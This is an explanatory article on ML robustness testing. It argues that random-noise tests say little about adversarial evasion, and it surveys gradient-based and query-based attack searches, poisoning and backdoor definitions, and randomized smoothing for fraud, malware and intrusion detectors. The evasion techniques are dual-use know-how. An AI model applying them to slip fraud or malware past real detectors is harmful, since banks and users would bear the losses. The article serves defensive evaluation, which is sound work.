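# Why random-noise tests miss adversarial inputs and coordinated data poisoning

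## What a noise test measures

Banks use machine-learning models to decide which card payments to block, and antivirus companies use them to decide which files to quarantine. These models are security-sensitive because some people have a motive to make them err. Developers often run a noise test, in which they add random changes to a model's inputs and count its mistakes. This is a sound way to measure how accidental changes affect the model, but a good score is little evidence that the model would withstand changes chosen by an attacker.

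The first example is a fraud detector. Nobody can review every card payment by hand, so a model scores each one from its recorded fields, such as the amount and the type of card. Card fraud losses reached $33.41 billion worldwide in 2024, according to *FraudBench*, a set of robustness tests for financial models (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026). Fraud is rare, making up 0.17% of 284,807 transactions in one public dataset, so a program that approved all of them would be right 99.83% of the time but catch no fraud. A fraudster also controls only some of the fields, such as the amount and anything typed into a form, and can't change the credit bureau's file on the cardholder.

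For *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) collected 3.2 million files, turned each into a list of up to 2,568 numbers (file size, header entries, counts of telltale strings) and trained a decision-tree model to detect malware using the first 52 weeks of the collection. On files from the next 12 weeks, the model caught 94.48% of the malware while raising a false alarm on 1% of harmless files. They also set aside 6,315 malicious files that had at first been missed by all of the roughly 70 antivirus products that scanned them. When they mixed these with harmless test files, a summary score that rewards catching malware without false alarms (1 is perfect) fell from 0.9971 to 0.5722. Part of that drop occurred because malware was much scarcer in the mixture. But scarcity can't be the main reason, because the detector scored 0.8992 on another mixture in which malware was scarcer still and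 came from families absent from the training data. The score on a random sample of malware was a poor guide to performance on files that had already evaded other detectors, which are not a random sample.

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks on such models by when they happen. In an evasion attack, the model is already trained and in use, and the attacker alters an input, such as a file, a payment record or a burst of network traffic. The altered item is called an adversarial input. In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds or changes training examples so that the model learns the wrong thing before it is deployed. A backdoor attack involves both stages, since the attacker plants a behavior during training and triggers it later. Tests also differ in how much the simulated attacker knows. A white-box test gives the attacker full knowledge of the model, including its training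 data and internal design. A black-box test gives little or none, though the attacker may still submit inputs and see the outputs. NIST concedes that white-box assumptions are very strong but justifies them as a check against the worst adversary. A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can change.

A noise test has no attacker in it.

### Running the test

The tester picks a type and size of random change, draws a new change for each test input, runs the model on the altered inputs and reports how often the model is right. The tester usually repeats this at several sizes.

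*Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) contains a careful example. The researchers trained an intrusion detector, a model that flags hostile network traffic, on unaltered data. At test time they added to each numerical feature $j$ a random amount

$$\delta_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\ \varepsilon^2\hat\sigma_j^2),$$

that is, a draw from a bell curve centered on zero whose spread is a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the feature's own spread $\hat\sigma_j$ in the training data. Scaling the noise this way keeps it proportionate, whether a feature counts bytes in the millions or is a ratio between 0 and 1. They used fractions of 5%, 10% and 25%. On NSL-KDD, a standard collection of labeled network records, the detector's F1 score (a blend of how many attacks it catches and how many of its alarms are real) went from 0.978 without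 noise to 0.891, 0.858 and 0.813. More than half the damage came with the smallest noise. The stated purpose was to imitate failing sensors and measurement error, and for two other datasets, where detection suffered badly, the researchers wrote that they could not claim robustness to measurement noise. They claimed nothing about attackers.

The best-known design comes from image recognition. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 kinds of corruption to images at five levels of severity. Many have a physical cause. Gaussian noise, for example, appears in photographs taken in low light, and impulse noise can come from bit errors. For each kind, they added up a model's error rates over the five levels and divided by the total for AlexNet, an older network, because fog is harder for any model to handle than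 a change in brightness. The final score is the average of these ratios over all 15 kinds. They also discouraged developers from training on the test corruptions, since a model can learn to cope with one kind of blur and still fail on another.

An equivalent test for a fraud detector would swap digits at random to imitate typing mistakes, or blank fields at random to imitate missing data. These tests are worthwhile because clerks mistype and data feeds drop fields every day, and a good detector should keep working when they do. The tests are also fair, because a clerk's mistakes don't depend on where the model is weak. To test training data in the same way, the tester flips a random share of the labels, retrains the model and measures how much worse it gets.

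### What the percentage means

Suppose the tester makes 1,000 independent draws and the model gets every one right. The true failure rate need not be zero. If it is $p$, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent draws is $(1-p)^n$, and the largest $p$ that still leaves a 5% chance of such a clean run solves

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

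With $n = 1{,}000$, this gives a bound of just under 0.3%. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) credits the rule to the statistician Hanley and addresses surgeons who had reported series of operations without serious complications and concluded that the technique was safe. Drawing 10,000 clean samples tightens the bound to 0.03%, but no number of draws brings it to zero.

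The bound covers only inputs drawn the same way as those tested. Testing a thousand noisy copies of a single payment limits the failure rate only around that payment, and a thousand noisy copies of ten payments are not a thousand independent samples of a bank's traffic. The kind of noise matters as much as the choice of records, so a claim that a model is "robust to noise" is incomplete unless it specifies the kind. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested one ordinary image classifier under three kinds of noise at the same nominal size. Among images the classifier had originally got right, 47.07% of answers stayed correct under uniform noise, in which every value in a range is equally likely. The figure was 30.6% under Gaussian noise and 29.79% under Laplace noise, which mixes many small changes with a few large ones.

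An attacker chooses inputs after studying the model or its answers, rather than drawing them from any of these distributions, so the 0.3% figure does not apply to those inputs.

### The average and the worst case

Underneath are two different questions. How often does a random change cause an error? And does any permitted change cause one? Write $f$ for the model, $x$ for an input with correct label $y$, drawn from the data $\mathcal{D}$, and $\delta$ for the change. Let $\mathcal{N}$ be the noise distribution and $\gamma$ the perturbation budget, the largest change that the test allows. The average-case error is

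$$E_{\text{avg}} = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D},\ \delta\sim\mathcal{N}}\big[\,f(x+\delta)\neq y\,\big]$$

and the worst-case error is

$$E_{\text{worst}} = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,\text{some } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|\le\gamma \text{ gives } f(x+\delta)\neq y\,\big].$$

A noise test estimates the average error, which weights each change to an input by how often the noise produces it. The worst-case error counts the whole input as a failure if even one permitted change causes an error. If one permitted change in a million to a fraudulent payment fools the detector, that payment adds a millionth of an error to the average and a full error to the worst case. A noise test with 1,000 draws on that payment has about a 0.1% chance of hitting the bad change.

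The average can't exceed the worst case as long as the noise stays inside the budget. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) includes this limit on the noise in its definition. Ordinary Gaussian noise is unbounded, so a tester has to cut off its tails to compare the average with the worst case. Even then, a low average doesn't give a useful upper bound on the worst case.

PRBench measured this gap in practice. Its ordinary image classifier was right on 94.85% of clean images, and when small uniform noise was added to the images it got right, the answer stayed correct in 97.64% of draws. Under AutoAttack, a suite of programs that search for damaging changes, its accuracy was 0.0%. Training on noisy images raised the noise score to 99.12% but left accuracy under attack at 0.0%. Across ten training methods, small-noise scores ranged only from 97.64% to 99.68%, while accuracy under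 attack ranged from 0.0% to 49.05%. The small-noise score would therefore have been almost no help in choosing a model that resists attack.

Heavier noise separated the models better. At four times the noise size, the ordinary model kept 47.07% of its correct answers, the noise-trained model 70.48%, and a model trained on adversarial inputs 94.85%. The adversarially trained model was also 46.34% accurate under attack, though the training lowered its clean accuracy by 11 points. The noise-trained model beat the ordinary model by 23 points on the heavier noise test but did no better against AutoAttack. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training against attacks generally brings resistance to noise, but that the reverse does not hold.

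The average can still be the right thing to measure. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, argues that it is more practical than the worst case for a system in a benign environment, because engineers there only need to keep the risk below an acceptable level, not drive it to zero. Zhao ties the worst case to malicious settings and security. Robey (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, proposes a compromise, robustness "to most rather than to all perturbations", because training for the worst case can be overly conservative. That seems reasonable for a camera in the rain, but a fraudster would look for the few perturbations a fraud detector isn't robust to.

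### Noise presented as an attack

Some researchers confuse random noise with adversarial attacks in published work. In *BERTector*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) adapted BERT, an early language model, to classify network records as hostile or normal. To test it "under adversarial attacks", they added four kinds of random noise to 10,000 records from NSL-KDD and compared its performance with that of eight other models. They wrote that the noise was meant to simulate an attacker who interferes with the numbers in the traffic to avoid detection.

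| Noise added | BERTector's accuracy | Best of the eight others |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9928 | 0.9918 |
| Poisson | 0.9374 | 0.8279 |
| Uniform | 0.7678 | 0.6327 |
| Gaussian | 0.7336 | 0.6549 |
| Laplace | 0.7407 | 0.6685 |

They concluded that the model "can effectively combat various types of adversarial perturbation".

The experiment does show that BERTector copes with these four kinds of random noise better than the models it was compared with. Its lead of 7 to 14 percentage points under noise is too large to be chance, because with 10,000 test records, the random choice of records moves each accuracy by less than one point either way. The paper doesn't give the size of the noise, so nobody can compare the figures with another study's or relate them to any real fault.

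The experiment provides no evidence about evasion because no step searches for a change that would hurt the model. The works that Hu and colleagues cite for their perturbations include the image benchmark by Hendrycks and Dietterich, who state explicitly that no adversary chooses the perturbations in their benchmark.

The errors themselves point the wrong way too. An intruder wants hostile traffic to pass as normal. Working back from the published precision and recall, about 54% of the test records are attacks, and under Gaussian noise the share of normal records that BERTector flags goes from about 1.4% to about 43%. The share of attacks it misses rises from 0.1% to 12.7%. Roughly three quarters of its mistakes under that noise are therefore false alarms. That is a serious fault in a detector, and a security team would want to know about it, but it is mostly the opposite of what an evading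 intruder is after. (A program that labeled everything hostile would miss no attacks and score 54%, about as well as the three neural networks in the comparison did under Gaussian noise.)

Some of the lost accuracy may also come from noise that made the records stop looking like network records, which an intruder would have every reason to avoid. BERTector takes each record as text. Under BERT's standard method of splitting text into pieces, the longest record grew from 123 pieces to 485 or more with uniform, Gaussian or Laplace noise, but only to 129 with Poisson noise. This is probably because Poisson noise comes in whole numbers, while the other kinds turn a whole-number count into a long decimal. Poisson noise also hurt BERTector's accuracy least.

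*Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) reports a test of intrusion detectors that uses the model's own gradients to search for changes within a stated budget, whereas random noise involves no search. At the smallest budget, one neural network had 85.0% accuracy after a single-step search and 68.6% after a many-step search. A random forest, a model built from many decision trees, fell to 26.9% under the many-step search. The set-up differs too much from BERTector's to compare the percentages directly. But the neural network's drop from 85.0% to 68.6% came from better searching alone, since the model and the budget were unchanged.

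## Why random changes rarely find the inputs an attacker would choose

An input made of $d$ numbers is a point in a space of $d$ dimensions. A classifier divides that space into regions, one for each answer, separated by surfaces called decision boundaries. A change to the input alters the model's answer only if it moves the input across a boundary. The shortest such change goes straight to the nearest point on the boundary, but in a space of many dimensions, nearly every random change is almost parallel to the boundary.

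### The geometry of a flat boundary

Suppose the boundary near an input is flat and lies at distance $r$. Choose coordinates so that the first axis points straight at it. A random direction is then a vector $u = (u_1, \dots, u_d)$ of length 1, so its squared components add up to 1. No axis is special, so on average each component gets an equal share:

$$\mathbb{E}[u_1^2] = \frac{1}{d}, \qquad\text{so typically}\qquad |u_1| \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt d}.$$

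A random change of length $L$ therefore moves the input only about $L/\sqrt d$ toward or away from the boundary, with equal probability. To cover the distance $r$ to the boundary, $L$ has to be about $r\sqrt d$. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard proved this for flat boundaries and extended it to slightly curved ones in *Robustness of classifiers* (2016).

The same factor appears in a model that adds up 150,528 inputs and answers according to whether the total passes a threshold. An image 224 pixels square, a common input size for image classifiers, has that many color values. Raising every input by 1 raises the total by 150,528. Raising or lowering each input by 1 according to a coin toss typically moves the total by only about $\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 388$, because most of the changes cancel. The two changes have the same length, but the chosen one moves the total about 388 times as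 far.

Suppose the boundary is at distance 1 and the random changes have length 10. With 150,528 inputs, the movement toward the boundary has a standard deviation of $10/388 \approx 0.026$. Crossing the boundary requires a movement of 1, or 38.8 standard deviations, which has a probability near $10^{-329}$. No feasible number of random changes would find an error, even though a single change of length 1 aimed straight at the boundary would cause one.

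The number of inputs makes an enormous difference:

| Inputs | Standard deviations needed | Chance that one random change crosses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.55 | about 29% |
| 2,568 | 5.1 | about 1 in 5 million |
| 3,072 | 5.5 | about 1 in 70 million |
| 150,528 | 38.8 | about $10^{-329}$ |

The second row has as many inputs as the longest file descriptions in EMBER2024, and the third has as many as a 32-by-32-pixel color image. The EMBER2024 detector uses decision trees, which have stepped boundaries, so the second row shows only the effect of the number of inputs.

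This argument is therefore weak for a fraud detector that reads 30 fields. A tester who made 1,000 random changes of length 10 would see about 290 errors and would almost certainly notice the problem. At length 2, the chance of an error falls to about 0.2% per draw. A run of 1,000 draws would still contain at least one error nearly nine times in ten, but the measured accuracy would be about 99.8%, which looks like a pass. A tester working with a small table can learn more from the same draws by also reporting how many inputs failed at least once. The case for simulating attacks on small tables must rest mainly on other evidence, such as the searches against intrusion detectors described above.

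An attacker can do much more damage than random noise even when limited to a small share of the possible directions. Fawzi and colleagues also considered an attacker who can search for the best change only within $m$ randomly selected directions. For a flat boundary, the shortest successful change is then about $r\sqrt{d/m}$. If $m$ is a hundredth of $d$, this is only 10 times as long as the best possible change, which on a large image may still be too small to notice. They checked the formula on four networks, trained on handwritten digits, small photographs and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For subspaces as small as a hundredth of the full dimension, the average measured length was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the prediction.

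### How real networks compare

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, give a firm upper limit on the chance of crossing. Their Theorem 1 covers random changes drawn evenly from a ball of radius $L$ around the input, with a flat boundary at distance $r \le L$:

$$\Pr[\text{the change crosses the boundary}] \;\le\; \frac12\left(1-\frac{r^2}{L^2}\right)^{d/2}.$$

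The formula has a geometric explanation. The successful changes fill the part of the ball beyond the boundary, called a cap. This cap fits inside half of a smaller ball, centered on the nearest boundary point, with radius $\sqrt{L^2-r^2}$. In $d$ dimensions, volume grows as the $d$th power of the radius, so when $d$ is large, even a slightly smaller ball has a tiny share of the volume. With $r=1$, $L=10$ and 150,528 inputs, the successful share is at most about $1.5\times10^{-329}$, in line with the estimate above.

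They then measured the gap on image classifiers. For CIFAR-10 (small photographs), Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and a set of German traffic signs, they trained a separate network to tell each pair of classes apart. They used two ready-made networks, ResNet50 and VGG19, for ImageNet. For each image that a network classified correctly, they ran a simple attack and recorded the size of the smallest change it found. Where the attack succeeded, they applied 2,000 random changes at fixed multiples of that size and counted the image as a failure if any of them altered the answer. The figures below are for test images, and those for the first three collections are medians over several pairs of classes.

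| Images | Inputs | Open to attack | Of those, failed at up to 2× the attack's size | Up to 5× | Up to 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 89.96% | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 53.01% | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| Traffic signs | 2,700 | 77.00% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 150,528 | 94.2% | almost none | almost none | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | 97.07% | almost none | almost none | 1.4% |

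The pattern broadly agrees with the theory. Random changes twice the size of a successful attack almost never worked, and the networks with the most inputs were the most resistant to the largest noise. The counts also make noise look more effective than it is on a typical draw, because a picture counted as a failure if even one of its 2,000 random draws was misclassified. In one example, a picture of an aeroplane failed on 4 of its 2,000 draws at ten times the attack's size, so a test reporting the average would have scored it at 99.8%.

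But the ResNet50 figure of 2.5% is far higher than a flat boundary at the recorded distance would allow, and the paper doesn't explain why. Part of the excess comes from the counting, because a switch to any of 999 other classes on any of 2,000 draws could count. Together, the number of classes and the number of draws multiply the probability by at most about two million, which raises $10^{-329}$ only to about $10^{-323}$.

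The more likely reason is that many boundaries were closer than the recorded attack size. The attack followed a single direction and tried 256 evenly spaced lengths from 0 to 5, so its result is only an upper limit on the distance. For an image very close to a boundary, even the smallest step, about 0.02, could be many times longer than necessary. If the boundary is flat, the attack on an ImageNet picture would have to be about 11 times longer than the shortest successful change for there to be an even chance that at least one of 2,000 draws crosses the boundary. This was plausibly true of one picture in 40. For CIFAR-10 the corresponding factor is only 1.6, so the 40.57% failure rate at ten times the attack's size is unsurprising.

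Curvature in the boundary could also contribute. Suppose an input sits inside a ball-shaped region, at distance 1 from its surface. A random change of length 10 is almost certain to go roughly at right angles to the shortest way out. By Pythagoras, it still leaves the region if the ball's radius is less than about 50, so nearly every random change would succeed, however many inputs the model has. When Fawzi and colleagues plotted slices through the boundaries of real networks, they found little curvature except at "junctions", where the boundaries with two different classes meet. An image near a junction could therefore fail under noise much more often than the flat formula predicts. Repeating the experiment with a stronger attack would show how much of the 2.5% is due to overestimated distances and how much to curvature.

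Sutton and colleagues also tried adding noise during training. With their heaviest noise, which could shift any color value by its full range, accuracy at telling birds from cats fell from 85.20% to 76.40%, while the share of correctly classified images open to attack rose from 89.96% to 92.41%. The results were somewhat better for aeroplanes and automobiles, where that share fell from 86.88% to 74.40%, but accuracy dropped by 12 points. Noise training failed more completely for Zhang and colleagues, whose model had zero accuracy under attack.

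### When the gap closes

Sutton and colleagues describe a case in which random changes do expose the weakness, however many dimensions the input has. They imagine two classes that each fill half of a ball, with the boundary along the flat face between them. If the halves touch, the chance that random noise changes an answer does not shrink toward zero as dimensions are added, as it does when a gap separates them.

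This happens because in high dimensions most of a half-ball's volume lies close to its flat face. In a ball of radius 1, a typical point is about $1/\sqrt d$ from this boundary. A random change of length $L$ moves the point toward or away from the boundary by about $L/\sqrt d$, so both distances shrink at the same rate as $d$ grows. The chance of a wrong answer therefore stays near $\arctan(L)/\pi$ when $d$ is large. For $L=1$, that is one draw in four. The noise finds these errors because it is still $\sqrt d$ times as long as the distance to the boundary, as the flat argument requires.

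This exception is little help to a developer whose model has passed a noise test. A model with no margin around its typical inputs would make many mistakes under noise and fail the test. A model that passes has enough margin to do so, and the same margin keeps the test from finding the nearby errors.

The gap can also narrow when a model ignores most of its inputs. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) showed that the $\sqrt d$ factor usually holds for several other kinds of noise, including noise that changes every input by an independent random amount within fixed limits. The exception is a model that uses only one input. Suppose a fraud detector reads 1,000 fields but decides by the payment amount alone, and the amount is $a/2$ from the threshold. Uniform noise that shifts every field by up to $a$ in either direction will push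 the amount across the threshold a quarter of the time, regardless of the other 999 fields. The number of columns in a table can therefore overstate the gap, so a tester needs to know how many of them influence the decision.

### What attacks reveal about accidents

The gap has led some researchers to doubt the value of attack tests rather than noise tests. Safety engineers sometimes use a successful attack as evidence that a model might fail by accident, but the geometry gives little support for that inference. In *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, Rossolini (2026) examined this on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by drawing up to 700,000 random changes per image, each the same size as the attack under comparison. An image counted as a failure if any draw caused an error. Attacks still broke many more images than random search did, and the two rates became comparable only when the permitted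 change was large.

Rossolini also proposes a way to measure how typical an attack's direction is. Let $v$ be a vector of length 1 pointing in that direction. The tester draws

$$\xi \sim \mathcal{N}(\kappa v,\, I),$$

which is ordinary Gaussian noise with a push of strength $\kappa$ toward the attack, and rescales the result to the attack's own size. At $\kappa = 0$ the noise has no preferred direction. As $\kappa$ grows, the draws close in on the attack itself. The measure is the share of draws that cause an error at a given $\kappa$. If errors are common at low $\kappa$, the attack has found a broad region of failure that ordinary noise might enter. If they appear only at high $\kappa$, the region is narrow.

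Rossolini uses $\kappa = d^{1/4}$ as a reference point, which is about 20 for an ImageNet picture. The push is gentle at this value. Only about 5% of a typical draw's length points along the attack, so the draw is still within about three degrees of a right angle to it.

On ResNet-50, with attacks limited to a length of 1, a 20-step search changed the answer for 99.9% of images, but at the reference point only 5.3% of draws around its results caused an error. A weaker one-step search succeeded on 80.1% of images, and 11.7% of draws around its results caused errors. The stronger search was therefore worse at finding regions that noise might reach, even though it broke the model more often. For a search that Rossolini designed to favor broad regions, the share of draws that caused errors was slightly higher, at 12.8%.

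Attack success is therefore a poor estimate of accidental failure. Rossolini found that the model's confidence was a more useful sign. With a weak push toward the attack, most of the high-risk images were ones the model had been unsure about from the start, while confident answers held up. As the push grew stronger, confident answers began to fail too. Confidence may therefore help an engineer worried about faulty sensors, but it offers much less protection against an attacker who chooses the direction of the change.

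It matters less that a failure region is narrow when a model is security-sensitive, because a fraudster needs only one payment to go through. A little random noise also may not undo an attack. If the altered input lies well past a flat boundary, a random change is as unlikely to bring it back as it was to carry the original input across.

### What errors under noise reveal about attacks

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that the two kinds of failure are closely linked. Consider Gaussian noise that changes each input by a random amount with standard deviation $\sigma$. Its movement straight toward a flat boundary also has standard deviation $\sigma$, however many inputs there are. If the boundary is at distance $r$, the error rate under noise is $\mu = \Phi(-r/\sigma)$, where $\Phi(t)$ is the share of a standard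 bell curve that lies below $t$. Turning this around gives

$$r = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

A tester can therefore estimate the distance to the nearest error from the error rate alone. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and a 1% error rate, the nearest error is 0.23 away. For a CIFAR-10 image, the noise has a typical length of 5.54, about 24 times that distance. An attacker can thus need only a very small change to cause an error, even when the error rate under random noise looks low.

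They tested the formula on several networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate, then searched in many steps for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to the error they found was close to the flat-boundary prediction. They also used a theorem that needs no assumption about the boundary's shape. If Gaussian noise around an input produces errors at rate $\mu$, below one half, then at least half of the noisy versions lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. The theorem applies to the noisy versions, not the original input, but it means that a model with a substantial error rate under noise cannot be safe from small chosen changes to those noisy inputs.

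A noise test is an easy way to reject a bad defense. Ford and colleagues examined several published defenses for ImageNet that other researchers had already shown to be ineffective. None improved accuracy under Gaussian noise, so a noise test would have given reason to doubt them much earlier.

A test that finds no errors is harder to use. By the rule of three, 1,000 draws without an error put the error rate below 0.3% with 95% confidence. If the boundary is flat, the nearest error is then at least $2.75\sigma$ away. For an ImageNet picture, that distance is only 0.7% of the length of the noise, so a model that withstands very heavy noise may still fail on a much smaller change. Even 700,000 draws without an error would raise the minimum distance only to about $4.45\sigma$.

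The boundary may also not be flat. In an example from Ford and colleagues, an ImageNet network mistook 0.1% of the noisy versions of a panda picture for a miniature poodle. The formula, which assumes a flat boundary, put the nearest error at a distance of 0.246, and a search aimed at "miniature poodle" found one at 0.189. A search that accepted any wrong answer found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance. They also report that a digit classifier trained on adversarial inputs resisted small chosen changes better than an ordinary one but did no better under noise. An estimate from noise can therefore put the nearest error too far away or too close, and a tester can't tell which from the noise test alone.

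Zhang and colleagues' results don't necessarily contradict the link. Training on noise can move the boundary further from typical inputs, which raises the noise score. But an attack will still succeed if the boundary remains within its perturbation budget. Ford and colleagues found that training on Gaussian noise moderately improved robustness to small attacks, though less than training on adversarial inputs did.

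Their results also show that attack tests can't replace tests on ordinary image corruption. Training on adversarial inputs cut one CIFAR-10 model's accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3% on images with severely altered contrast, and a developer who tested only resistance to attack would have missed the loss.

### Turning noise into a guarantee

Noise can protect a model against chosen changes if it becomes part of how the model decides. In randomized smoothing, the developer builds a new classifier around an existing one. To classify an input, the new classifier makes many noisy copies, runs the original on each and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how large a change this vote can withstand. If the original gives the leading answer on at least a share $p > 1/2$ of noisy copies, then no change shorter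 than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the vote.

The proof shows that, among original models that return the leading answer with probability $p$, the most fragile has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. A change of length $\ell$ lowers the leading answer's share for that model to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \ell/\sigma)$, which stays above one half as long as $\ell$ is less than $R$. Any other model with the same $p$ does at least as well, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the boundary being flat, unlike the estimate that Ford and colleagues make from the same kind of data. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, the guarantee covers every change up to a length of 0.58.

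In 2019, one smoothed classifier was correct and provably stable against every change up to a length of 0.5 on 49% of ImageNet test images. The best figure was 37% at a length of 1 and 12% at a length of 3. A change of length 1 can take one color value from its minimum to its maximum, or shift 1,000 values by 8 steps out of 255 each. The protection reduced accuracy on unaltered images, to 67% for the classifier behind the 49% figure and 44% for the one behind the 12% figure.

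Certification was also slow. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image, which took 110 seconds on ImageNet. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer, the sample can support a radius of only about $3.8\sigma$ at their 99.9% confidence level. A larger guarantee needs many more copies or heavier noise, and heavier noise makes the images harder to classify. Predicting without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the classifier declined to answer on 12% of images because the vote was too close.

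Sutton and colleagues object that defenses built on random noise need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of inputs, because so few samples change the answer. This is a fair criticism of using random changes to search for an ordinary model's nearby errors. It doesn't refute the smoothing guarantee, which relies on a long run of matching answers and doesn't require any sample to produce an error. The number of samples needed for a given $R/\sigma$ doesn't depend on the number of inputs.

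The guarantee, however, covers only the smoothed classifier, not the model inside it. If a developer runs 100,000 noisy copies through a fraud detector, sees no errors and then deploys the detector without the vote, the guarantee doesn't apply to the deployed system. That inner model also has to classify noisy inputs well, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. Their guarantee measures changes by straight-line distance, which suits pixels much better than the fields of a payment. Adding Gaussian noise to a card type makes no sense, and straight-line distance can't meaningfully measure a fraudster's switch from one card type to another.

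## Tests that search for the worst permitted input

A worst-case test uses a program to search for a permitted change to each input that makes the model err, rather than changing the input at random. The tester reports the number of inputs for which the program found such a change. This number depends on which changes the tester permits and how well the program searches.

### What the tester has to specify

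The test needs to specify the simulated attacker's goal. For an intrusion detector, it should start from hostile records and count how many the detector ends up labeling harmless. Many published tests instead count every error, including mistaking one kind of attack for another, so their figures can be much higher than the number of attacks that got through.

The tester also decides which parts of the input may change and by how much. For tabular data, the perturbation budget usually caps the change to each feature separately. If the tester has rescaled every feature to a standard deviation of 1, a budget of 0.3 allows all the features to change at once, each by up to 0.3 standard deviations.

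The test can be white-box or black-box. A black-box search may use the model's scores or only its final answers, and the tester limits how many inputs it can submit. In a transfer test, the tester trains a substitute model, runs the search only on the substitute, and then tries the inputs that fooled it on the target.

The result is usually an attack success rate or the model's accuracy under attack. Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers*, condense a range of budgets into one number, which they call the robustness index:

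$$\text{RI} = \frac{1}{\gamma_{\max}}\int_0^{\gamma_{\max}} \text{Acc}(\gamma)\,d\gamma.$$

The index is the model's average accuracy as the budget $\gamma$ grows from zero to its maximum. It makes models easy to rank, but a model whose accuracy falls steadily from 100% to zero still scores 0.5, so the index can hide a complete failure at the largest budget.

### How the search works

For an input $x$ with correct answer $y$, the program tries to solve

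$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\gamma}\ \ell(x+\delta,\,y),$$

where $\ell$ is the model's loss, a number that grows as the model becomes less confident in the correct answer. Searching for errors directly would be much harder, because an answer is either right or wrong and a wrong guess at $\delta$ gives no hint about where to look next. The loss shows whether the last change helped.

A gradient-based search calculates how quickly the loss rises as each feature changes. In a neural network, one calculation covers every feature, so the search works well on the high-dimensional inputs where random noise fails. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step that uses the whole budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps, recalculates the gradient after each one and pulls back any change that exceeds the budget.

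A query-based search submits altered inputs and uses only the model's outputs to decide what to try next. It takes many more runs of the model than a gradient-based search, but it works on models without useful gradients, such as decision trees.

### Why a failed search proves little

Any error that a search finds within the budget is a real one, so the error rate it reports can't exceed the true worst case:

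$$E_{\text{found}} \le E_{\text{worst}}.$$

This inequality does not determine how close the two are, so a low $E_{\text{found}}$ may mean that the model is robust or that the search was poor.

Rajhans and Khawarey's phishing results contain a clear case of a poor search. They trained a small neural network on 11,000 web addresses, each described by 30 features, and it was right on about 91% of unaltered test addresses. At a budget of 0.3 standard deviations, the single-step search cut accuracy to 30%, while a ten-step search left it at 72%. A good search with many steps should never do worse than a single-step search, because it can make the same change, so this ten-step search missed errors that the single-step search found.

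In a follow-up, *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarey (2026) traced the problem to the size of the steps. Each step moved a feature by at most 0.01, so ten steps could move it by at most 0.10, a third of the largest budget. (They mistakenly give the ten-step total as 0.30.) On UNSW-NB15, a collection of network records, lengthening the steps from 0.01 to 0.10 lowered the robustness index from 0.761 to 0.674. The single-step search had given 0.713. All three figures are for the same model.

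The follow-up also tested XGBoost, a popular method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. On phishing addresses, an XGBoost model had 98.1% clean accuracy. The index then depended almost entirely on the choice of search:

| Search | What it uses | Robustness index |
|---|---|---|
| ZOO | Gradients estimated from tiny trial changes | 0.980 |
| HopSkipJump | Final answers only | 0.653 |
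| Square Attack | Random changes, guided by the model's scores | 0.362 |

A tester who ran only ZOO would have concluded that the model was almost immune. A decision tree's score stays constant until a feature crosses a threshold, so ZOO's tiny trial changes usually have no effect and give the search no direction to follow. Giving ZOO ten times as many steps did not lower the index. The gap between ZOO and Square Attack averaged between 0.53 and 0.58 on each of four datasets, over five repetitions with different random seeds.

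Random changes rarely find errors in a noise test, which discards each draw and starts again. Square Attack also makes random changes, but it keeps any change that lowers the model's confidence in the right answer and builds on it, so 150 queries per input were enough to seriously reduce the model's accuracy.

Some defenses produce the same illusion in neural networks. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes gradient masking, in which a defense hides the gradients that a search relies on without fixing the underlying weakness. The model then scores well against gradient-based searches but fails against others.

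### Testing a defense with knowledge of it

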